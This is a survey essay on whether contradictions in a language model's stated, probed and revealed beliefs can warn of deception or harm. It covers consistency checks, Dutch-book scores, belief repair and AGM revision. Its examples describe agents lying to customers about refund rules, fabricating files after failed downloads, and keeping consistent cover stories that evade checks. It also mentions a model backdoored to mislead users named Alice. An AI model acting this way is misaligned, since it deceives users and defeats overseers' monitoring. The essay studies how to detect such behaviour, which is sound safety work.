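# Inconsistent beliefs in language models as an early warning of unsafe behaviour

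## What counts as a model's belief, and why contradictions might warn of harm

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies run these models as chatbots and as agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. Language models answer the same question differently on different occasions, and sometimes their actions contradict their statements. Many of these contradictions are simply errors, but some accompany deception. A developer who could tell them apart might catch a problem before it causes harm.

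*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces its test with a schematic example. A model working as a customer-service agent has a shop's written policy and a customer's record. Asked neutrally whether the customer has a right to a refund on the original card, it answers yes. It then receives a private note that the company would rather keep the money in-house. The note does not mention lying, but when the customer asks for the refund, the agent refuses and cites a made-up rule about opened packages. The test covers eighteen models and 112 customer-service cases from eight lines of business, and the customer has a valid claim in 64 of the cases. Under the business incentive alone, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several lines of business.

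Without the neutral question, an observer who reads the refusal cannot tell whether the agent lied or misread the policy. But the contradiction appears only after the agent has refused, so it exposes a lie too late to serve as a warning.

### Models, activations and probes

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model works. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. A series of computations called layers then revises those numbers, moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations.

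A model gets its abilities from training. In pre-training, developers have it predict each next word in an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal settings, or weights, to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training that shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

A probe is a small separate classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many statements known to be true or false through the model, records the activations, and trains the classifier to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. The classifier's input is only the activations, not the text of the statements. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true.

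"Belief" here means whatever state best explains a model's answers and actions about a proposition. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A model's stated belief is what it answers when asked about the proposition. Its probed belief is what a probe classifies as true or false from its activations. Its revealed belief is the one that would best explain its choices. Suppose an agent tries to download a report and the download fails. If it says it has the report when asked, that is its stated belief. A probe might classify the sentence "the report is on the disk" as false. If the agent then writes a file with the report's name and invented contents, its revealed belief is that it has no report.

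Revealed belief is the hardest of these to determine, because choices depend on wants as well as beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that if you know what an agent wants and what it does, you can often work out what it believes. This is manageable with animals, because we can safely guess that they are motivated by hunger and fear. With a language model, we are unsure of both the wants and the beliefs.

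### Two accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief, and the disagreement changes what a contradiction means.

On the interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) names Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett as defenders of this view. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The belief need not correspond to any particular thing inside the system. Smith and colleagues adopt this view for practical reasons. So far it fits highly capable models best. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted these models' answers and choices well, and those of weaker models much less well.

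For an interpretationist, a contradiction is at first a failed prediction. If a model's answers flip with every rewording, no attributed belief predicts them, so there is little point in attributing one. In the refund case, though, both answers are what one would expect if the agent believes the customer has a valid claim but wants to save the company money. Developers should worry about the motive that explains the contradiction.

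*Are language models rational?* (2024) takes the rival view that a belief is an internal state that represents the world and is judged correct by whether it is true. It also warns against inferring that a model knows something just because people can learn it from the model, since internal states can contain information without being states of knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, respecting logic and staying consistent when statements are reworded. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output, which researchers can check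 by altering the activations and seeing whether the answers get worse.

On this view, a contradiction may be a reason to doubt the measurement before doubting the model. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of a published truth probe, which had been trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not on negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A developer who trusted that probe would have seen many contradictions, nearly all of them produced by the probe. A clash between a representation and the model's answer begins to look like insincerity only when the representation does well on all four standards, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that models may have no such representation.

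### Four kinds of inconsistency

Two beliefs, or a belief and an action, are inconsistent if they cannot both be right under a stated rule. Without such a rule, every change of mind would count as inconsistent.

A model's answers can contradict each other across linked questions or when the same question is repeated. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) questioned models on linked statements such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". A model that accepts the first two and denies the last contradicts itself. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese models trained to censor political topics. The models frequently state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly,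 which suggests that they have the knowledge and that training suppresses it. The researchers favoured questions that produced this mixture, so their figures don't show how common it is.

**Answer against activations.** The model calls a claim false while a probe reads it as true. Neither side wins automatically, given how probes fail.

A model's actions can conflict with its stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. At that probability, the bet would earn an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 dollars per dollar staked, so refusing it conflicts with the stated probability if the goal is to win money. Smith and colleagues add that in pure conversation a model only talks, which leaves little action to compare with its words. Agents that edit files and call tools give an observer more actions to compare.

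A model can change its beliefs without fault, but a later belief conflicts with an earlier one when nothing the model learned in between justifies the change. The textbook rule is that after learning evidence E, confidence in a claim A should equal the earlier confidence in A supposing E were true, or P₁(A) = P₀(A | E). Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish changes that come from training, which alters the weights, from changes within a conversation, which disappear when it ends unless the system has some form of memory.

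### Lying, hallucination and role-play

The same contradiction can have different causes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. An honest error is a sincere statement of a false belief. A hallucination is a fluently invented detail, such as a court case that never took place, about which the model has no contrary belief. A hallucinating model may well invent something else when asked again, so a check that looks only for disagreement between answers will flag it along with a model that lies.

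Role-play is harder to separate from lying. A model playing a character says false things as an actor does, on the understanding that the audience knows they are false. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from Ren and colleagues' benchmark in which a secret service agent who knows of a security incident faces questions from the president. Gemini assured the president that all was secure and added stage directions about the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice. The benchmark's rule counts this response as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini took the scene to be real.

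They also found cases where a prompt seems to change the belief itself. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, it was very difficult to get it to admit to being Gemini, whereas a model playing a part in the benchmark's scenarios would almost always drop the part when told to stop. A model that sincerely believes it is Qwen contradicts its earlier answers without lying. Inferring a lie in the refund case therefore assumes that the belief shown in the neutral question lasts into the conversation with the customer. The assumption is reasonable there, because the policy and the record have not changed, and a note that the company wants to keep the money is no evidence about what the policy says. It is weaker wherever the second prompt brings in new facts or a new identity.

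### Why a contradiction might warn of harm

One argument is that an agent must have access to the truth in order to deceive. To set out to deny a valid refund, for example, it has to work out which remedy the customer can claim. That information must then be somewhere in the system, where an observer might find it with a neutral question or a probe. A small pilot in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* gives this argument mixed support. The researchers read the activations of two models and found that one held a signal of the customer's entitlement before it responded. In both models, however, the signal was lower at the moment of decision when the prompt explicitly called for deception. Some deception also doesn't require tracking the truth at all. Smith and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice,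 a behaviour that is probably more automatic than planned.

Another argument is that inconsistent models are harder to predict. Developers test a model in a limited number of situations and hope that it will behave the same way elsewhere. Ward and colleagues found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady over an interaction in some contexts, but in others the model matched whatever behaviour had come before. If a model's answers change with context, developers can infer less from a good safety test result about what it will do next. This is a reason to test more, but it is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, since the model may be inconsistent only about trivial matters.

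Contradictions may also be a sign that a model is partway through a change. Fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data, such as computer code with security holes, can produce broad harmful behaviour in areas the data never covered, an effect known as emergent misalignment. An agent can also depart gradually from its user's goal during a long task, without any retraining, which is called goal drift. In either case, some of the model's dispositions might shift before others, and the old and new ones would conflict for a while. This timing is a conjecture. If everything shifts at once, or if the harmful behaviour shifts first, contradictions would give no early warning.

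One objection is that a harmful model may be perfectly coherent. An agent need not contradict itself if it pursues a bad goal openly, or if nobody has asked about its goal. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller. There is also some evidence that models can become more coherent but less honest as they grow. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers to neutral questions more often, yet across 27 models honesty under pressure tended to fall as training compute rose (a rank correlation of about −0.6). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, which counts a lie only where a model's neutral answers agree with one another, so an inconsistent model has fewer chances to be counted as lying. Even so, ranking these models' honesty by their consistency would have put them in roughly the wrong order.

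### What an early warning has to do

A useful warning has to come early enough before the harm for someone to act. The time between the warning and the harmful behaviour is the lead time, which one might count in an agent's steps or in rounds of training. The warning also has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, because models often contradict themselves innocently. And it has to add to what ordinary behavioural tests show. Casademunt and colleagues found that asking the censored Qwen models to classify their own answers caught falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to do it, so any more elaborate detector has to outperform this simple method.

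Detectors are usually judged by their AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case, such as a deceptive run, above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest runs score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC doesn't determine what score should trigger an alarm, and a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if harm is rare.

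The value of an AUROC or any other result depends on when and where researchers took their measurements. Evidence is concurrent when the contradiction and the harm appear together, as in the refund case. It is cross-model when less safe models contradict themselves more often than safer ones. Cross-model evidence can help people choose between models, but the models usually differ in size and training too, and it cannot be used to predict when a particular model will misbehave. An early warning needs predictive evidence, in which a signal measured beforehand forecasts what the same model does later.

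There is evidence that a model's activations can predict deception before it happens. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. In each run they marked the first step at which the agent committed itself, either by admitting the failure or by doing something like fabricating a file. They then trained a detector on activations from before that step. It reached an AUROC of 0.894 on 500 test runs, half of them deceptive. When they also withheld the last seven steps before the decision, the AUROC was 0.904, but only runs with more than seven earlier steps could be included, so the two figures may not describe the same runs. Detectors using only the first step averaged 0.512, barely better than chance, and the average rose to 0.80 after ten steps.

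That is a real lead time, but it was measured on one model. The detector learns whatever distinguishes the activations of honest runs from those of deceptive ones, and it never compares one belief with another. The result makes it plausible that signs of deception appear inside a model before the deception itself, but it leaves open whether contradictions are among those signs.

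## Checking a model's answers against one another

The easiest contradictions to look for are between a model's own answers. Finding them doesn't require access to activations, so outsiders can test a commercial model. Most of the checks also work when nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing in one conversation and a 50% chance of failing in another, the two figures cannot both be right, whether or not the bill passes.

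### Building a consistency check

A researcher builds a consistency check by choosing a proposition, writing questions logically related to it, asking the model each question separately, and measuring how far the answers break the rule that connects them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated these steps for questions about future events. They took 242 questions from the prediction websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another set from news articles. A language model then wrote the related questions, such as the negation of each original or two originals joined by "and". The tested models answered every question with a probability.

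The rules come from probability theory. If P(A) is the probability that the model gives to A, the main ones are these:

| Check | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 for rain, 0.5 for no rain |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A′), where A′ rewords A | 0.6 for "Ann will beat Bo", 0.4 for "Bo will lose to Ann" |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | 0.4 for winning the final, 0.3 for reaching it |
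| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.4 for both |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.6 for at least one |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for both, 0.8 for at least one |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B given A, 0.4 for both |

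The and/or check can catch inconsistencies that the previous two checks miss. The four numbers in its example are within the limits for "and" and for "or", but the two sums, which should be equal, are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0.

### Sure losses and the arbitrage score

One way to measure a contradiction between probabilities is by how much money a bettor who relied on them would be certain to lose. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A. If it treats those numbers as fair prices, it should be willing to pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. Buying both costs $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the model loses $0.20 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when the set is incoherent,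 meaning that no single probability distribution fits all of them.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turned this theorem into a test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A model's score is the largest guaranteed profit a computer can find by betting against its forecasts, using tickets worth $1 in total. In the example above, the best choice is half a ticket of each kind, for a profit of $0.10. To remove the contradiction, each probability has to move by the same amount, 0.10, to 0.6 and 0.4.

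The forecasts were about share prices. In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall in a band just below zero, 0.3833 for the band just above zero, and 0.8167 for the two bands together. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. Someone trading tickets at these prices could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow band, sell a third of a ticket on the combined band, and earn about 0.011 whatever the share did. Nobody trades with the model, so the profit is only a measure of the inconsistency.

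Paleka and colleagues use a different imaginary market for their arbitrage score. The model's probabilities are the opening prices, and a trader can move any price from p to q. If the statement turns out to be true, the trader earns log q − log p. If it turns out to be false, the trader earns log(1 − q) − log(1 − p). The arbitrage score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee across all the outcomes that logic allows. For a question and its negation, it comes to

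V = −2 log( √(P(A) × (1 − P(not A))) + √((1 − P(A)) × P(not A)) ).

For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the score is −2 log(√0.35 + √0.15), or about 0.043, and the trader's best new prices are about 0.60 and 0.40. The score is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1.

The same method works for any rule in the table, with only the list of possible outcomes changing. For the "and" check, the list leaves out any case where A and B are both true but "A and B" is false. Since every check yields a profit in the same unit, researchers can add up the results of different checks. The logarithms also make the score stricter when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.010 and 0.057. In the second pair, the answers imply an 11% and a 1% chance of not-A, an elevenfold difference.

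Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more. By that standard o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from prediction websites and 52% of those from news articles. It failed the consequence check less often, at 27% and 18% respectively.

### Repairing contradictions with BeliefBank

Earlier work treated beliefs as either true or false and tried to repair contradictions between them. In *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a memory called BeliefBank to a question-answering model without retraining it. BeliefBank stores the model's yes-or-no answers and its confidence in each. It also contains rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", each with a weight based on crowd workers' ratings of how reliably the rule holds.

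A program called a constraint solver then looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight, and the penalty for overruling one of the model's answers is the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that a poodle is a dog and 0.6 confident that a poodle has no tail, and the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, for a penalty of 0.8. Overruling the first answer has a penalty of 0.9 and overruling the second has a penalty of 0.6, so the solver overrules the second and concludes that a poodle has a tail. BeliefBank can also add related beliefs to the prompt and query the model again. The model first answered that swallows have gills, but it corrected this when the prompt included a reminder that swallows are not fish.

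Kassner and colleagues tested this on roughly 5,000 facts about 27 animals and plants, with about 12,000 rules. Among the rules whose "if" part the model accepted, they measured consistency as the share that its answers satisfied. Both the solver and the reminders made the answers more consistent and more accurate.

However, the solver has no access to the truth. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its answers on a topic, the easiest way to make them consistent may be to overrule the few correct ones. Repair also removes the contradictions that a monitor would look for as a warning, so a developer using a system like BeliefBank would have to keep the original answers.

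### Testing newer models

In 2026 several groups tested whether newer models obey the rules of logic and probability. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCT, a test suite for models that have had only pre-training. It covers negation, two kinds of implication, and two kinds of mutual exclusion, such as the fact that Paris can't be in both France and Germany. The researchers measure the probability of a particular next word, such as "dog" after "A golden retriever is a", rather than having the models answer questions.

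These probabilities need adjusting before they can represent beliefs. One small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as the end of a sentence about what a computer is not, because many other words would also fit. The researchers scale each probability up according to the number of plausible continuations, which raises 0.0055 to 0.58. In the sentence about what a computer is, "airplane" rises from 0.00003 to only 0.001.

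ProbCT also accounts for random guessing. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which is one of four combinations, so random guesses would satisfy it 75% of the time. A model must exceed 75% to pass. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B, and the two are treated as independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the model fails.

The models beat chance on negation in only 16% to 23% of cases. On simple implications, Google's Gemma 3 models got worse with size, from 79.7% for the smallest to 45.2% for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The larger models tended to give a specific claim, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", a higher probability than the general claim it implies, "a golden retriever is a mammal". Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. One possible explanation is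 that people rarely write that a golden retriever is a mammal, and a model that predicts text better will reflect that.

The way researchers obtain a probability can matter as much as the model they test. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compares Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In most of them, the task was to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did.

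The probabilities a model gives for a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the researchers read off the probability of "yes" as its next word, but by only 0.122 when they asked it to write down a probability. The direction of the error also changed. With the first method, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and "yes" to both in four. With the second, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in ten. Anyone who used only one of these methods would have attributed to the model a bias that comes partly from the method.

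Irrelevant remarks in the prompt can also create contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 60 days of a share's returns and asked it, in separate conversations, about 14 related outcomes for the next day. Some prompts included a note from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most notes made the forecasts less coherent, by a factor of about ten in the worst cases. The model gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so randomness was not the main cause of its contradictions. When the researchers asked all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. A monitor has to ask its questions in separate conversations, because a model given them together can make its answers consistent.

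*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives one reason why a model might contradict itself without being deceptive. If its training text comes from two writers with different styles, one of whom asserts a claim while the other denies it, a model that predicts this text perfectly will use the style of a question to guess which writer is likely to answer. If style identifies the writer 70% of the time, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. More training data of the same kind won't close the gap, because the model is already predicting the text correctly. Such contradictions should be most common where the sources disagree or the model is unsure. Dragonevskiy's tests on Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this. The typical violation was zero for questions about capital cities, but 0.43 for which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 for which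 of two rivers is longer, out of a maximum of 0.5.

### What consistency predicts

There is good evidence that more consistent models forecast more accurately. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Across forecasters built on eight models, the overall arbitrage score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. For error rates on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than general ability did.

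The individual checks varied widely in how closely they tracked forecasting accuracy. The conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match across their 15 models. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The least coherent model scored about a hundred times worse on coherence than the most coherent one, although their Brier scores differed little. Some of these models had training data from after the test dates and may have known the outcomes, which could have distorted the comparison.

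This evidence all comes from comparing different models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

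Dragonevskiy gives a version of a theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the total Brier score in every possible outcome. In the earlier example, changing 0.7 for A and 0.5 for not-A to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 if A is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if A is false. The gain is certain but small, and it is in the combined score for the two answers. If A is true, the forecast for A itself gets worse, falling from 0.7 to 0.6.

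Consistency also predicts how reliably a model keeps giving a correct answer when the prompt contains misleading material. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. By the usual standard of asking again and comparing answers, the model firmly believed these answers. The researchers then added misleading material to the prompt, and accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, then switched to Jacob Palis after other agents in the conversation agreed on Palis.

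Xu and colleagues thought that a fact would be more stable if the model also knew the facts around it. For each of 2,000 questions they wrote about eight others on related facts, which they call neighbours. Their neighbourhood score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers each neighbour correctly:

score = f × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m).

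If a model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbouring questions right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is the cube root of 0.4, or about 0.74.

They then compared how well the model's answers on high-scoring and low-scoring facts held up under pressure from other agents, which gave a wrong answer or steered the conversation towards a similar person or thing. They used only facts that the model had answered correctly every time. In the four models tested, accuracy fell by 23% to 29% for the 35% of facts with the lowest scores and by 11% to 19% for the 35% with the highest. The same gap appeared in Qwen2.5 models of every size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

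This comes closer to an early warning than the forecasting results do. The researchers computed the score without the misleading material, and it predicted which facts the same model would give up. But the score counts correct answers, so it requires an answer key and partly measures how much the model knows. A model that gives up a fact under pressure is also making a mistake, not deceiving anyone. Resistance to pressure isn't always safer, either. Xu and colleagues showed that training can make a model less likely to give up newly learned facts under pressure, but warn that the same method could make false beliefs harder to correct.

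None of these studies tested whether a consistency score predicts harmful behaviour. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research since 2019, lists the relationship between consistency and safety among the questions that still need study. It also reports that models' safeguards are easier to get around in languages other than English. This inconsistency is in the safeguards themselves, so it shows that a model is unreliable but not that contradictions elsewhere would have predicted it. The results of the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues are more discouraging, since larger models were more consistent but tended to be less honest under pressure.

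### How the checks fail

A model can be wrong, or lie, without contradicting itself. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but nobody can design a set of bets to exploit it without knowing what prices will do. A model that keeps to a well-constructed cover story passes a consistency check for the same reason. If it denies deleting a file, it can also say that the file was never deleted and that nobody needs to restore it. Some tests for deception compare answers to simple and complex questions in the hope that such a story will become inconsistent.

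A model can also pass consistency checks by giving uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything satisfies several of their checks. It satisfies every check in the table above except the conditional one, which it fails because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Li, He and Li found a similar loophole in their own test: a model passes everything if it always gives a probability of one third that a label applies, two thirds that it doesn't, and two thirds that one of the other two labels applies. Kassner and colleagues' solver could avoid most contradictions by calling everything false, so they added weaker reverse rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog", to penalise that solution.

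Training a model for consistency can make its answers consistent but uninformative. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to avoid Dutch books, and its typical negation violation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four training runs went wrong, with models either drifting towards 50% on everything or giving confident, consistent answers that had little to do with the truth. Rewarding correct answers to questions with known answers mostly fixed this, and eight of ten runs met the stability target. A low inconsistency score can mislead even without such training. The larger Qwen2.5-7B had almost no contradictions within a single question format, but it was also almost completely certain of most of its answers, so part of its consistency probably came from overconfidence.

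A model may seem inconsistent because the questions are badly written. Suppose a program tries to negate "Will the company release the product by the end of June?" by writing "Will the company release the product after June?" The company might never release it, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1, and a sensible forecaster will appear to contradict itself. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to check that each set of questions had the intended logical relation and to reject the rest. They also favoured combinations of related questions, to avoid asking, for example, for SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

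Mistakes in reading the answers are harder to spot. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", so the software recorded some answers as their opposites. A filter meant to catch unusable answers missed the problem, which was discovered only because the results contradicted those from other question formats. Dragonevskiy had to discard the whole run.

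Checking a large set of beliefs for complete coherence is computationally intractable in general, so the result of any practical test depends on which questions a researcher includes. Adding questions to a set never lowers Andrews and Sarkar's score, and in their experiments questions that linked two shares or several days exposed contradictions that simpler questions had missed. A developer who wants to track a model over time has to keep the questions, the surrounding prompt and the way of reading the answers the same, or the score may rise because the test has changed.

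## Checking how a model revises its beliefs

The checks described so far compare answers that a model gives on the same information. An agent keeps receiving new information as it works, and should change some of its answers in response. If it reports that a folder is empty and an hour later that the folder contains a file, the reports conflict, but they may both be correct if a colleague saved a file in between. Before calling a change inconsistent, a developer needs a rule for which changes the new information justifies. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed two sets of such rules. AGM theory covers beliefs that an agent either holds or doesn't hold, and Bayesian updating covers degrees of confidence.

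### The AGM theory of belief revision

AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, called the belief set or K, that contains everything that follows logically from it. So anyone who believes that Ann is in Rome and that Rome is in Italy also counts as believing that Ann is in Italy. Nobody works out all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what an agent is committed to believing.

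A belief set K can change in three ways. Expansion, written K + a, adds the sentence a and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ a, removes a and enough other beliefs that a no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K ∗ a, adds a and removes whatever would contradict it. An agent can revise its beliefs by first removing ¬a ("not a") and then adding a, so K ∗ a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a.

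Revision has six basic postulates. In the table, Cn(K) means everything that follows from K, ¬ means "not", ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ a = Cn(K ∗ a) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences |
| Success | a ∈ K ∗ a | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ a ⊆ K + a | The agent adds nothing beyond a and what follows from a and its old beliefs |
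| Vacuity | If ¬a ∉ K, then K ∗ a = K + a | If a conflicts with nothing, the agent adds it and gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If a is consistent, so is K ∗ a | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If a and b are logically equivalent, K ∗ a = K ∗ b | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Two further postulates together imply that if b is compatible with K ∗ a, learning "a and b" at once has the same result as learning a and then adding b.

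Contraction has its own postulates. The most disputed is Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ a) + a, which means that an agent who gives up a belief and then takes it back regains every belief it lost. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for it was the novel.

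### What the postulates leave open

Suppose an agent believes that last night's backup ran (p) and that if the backup ran, there is a new file in the folder (if p then q). It therefore believes there is a new file (q). It then opens the folder and finds none, so it learns not-q.

Success requires the agent to believe not-q, and Consistency then forbids it to keep both p and "if p then q", since together they imply q. The agent can keep the rule and conclude that the backup didn't run. It can instead keep its belief that the backup ran and conclude that the rule is wrong, perhaps because the backup saves its files elsewhere. Or it can suspend judgement about both. The postulates allow all three responses, so a monitor could flag an error only if the agent denied that the file was missing or continued to assert both the rule and that the backup ran.

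To choose among these outcomes, an agent needs to rank its beliefs by which it would give up first. Gärdenfors called this ranking epistemic entrenchment and suggested that general laws should usually be more entrenched than single facts, because they explain more. But two agents can have the same beliefs and rank them differently. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't. Likewise, two models could give the same answers now but different answers after learning the same news, without either being unreasonable.

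The postulates also don't protect beliefs unrelated to the new information, so an agent could satisfy them even if it dropped all its other beliefs whenever it learned something surprising. Researchers have proposed extra rules to prevent this. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) also points out that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems can only approximate it.

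Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, and it matters most for chatbots. If the new information is whatever the user has just said, Success requires a model to believe every user. Friedman and Halpern's *Belief Revision* describes a scientist who thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy book and a light one from a tower, and sees them land together. One surprising result probably won't change the scientist's mind, and the same caution seems reasonable when a stranger contradicts a model. One remedy is to treat the new information as the fact that the user made a claim, rather than as the claim itself. Some later versions of the theory let an agent reject new information, for example when it contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

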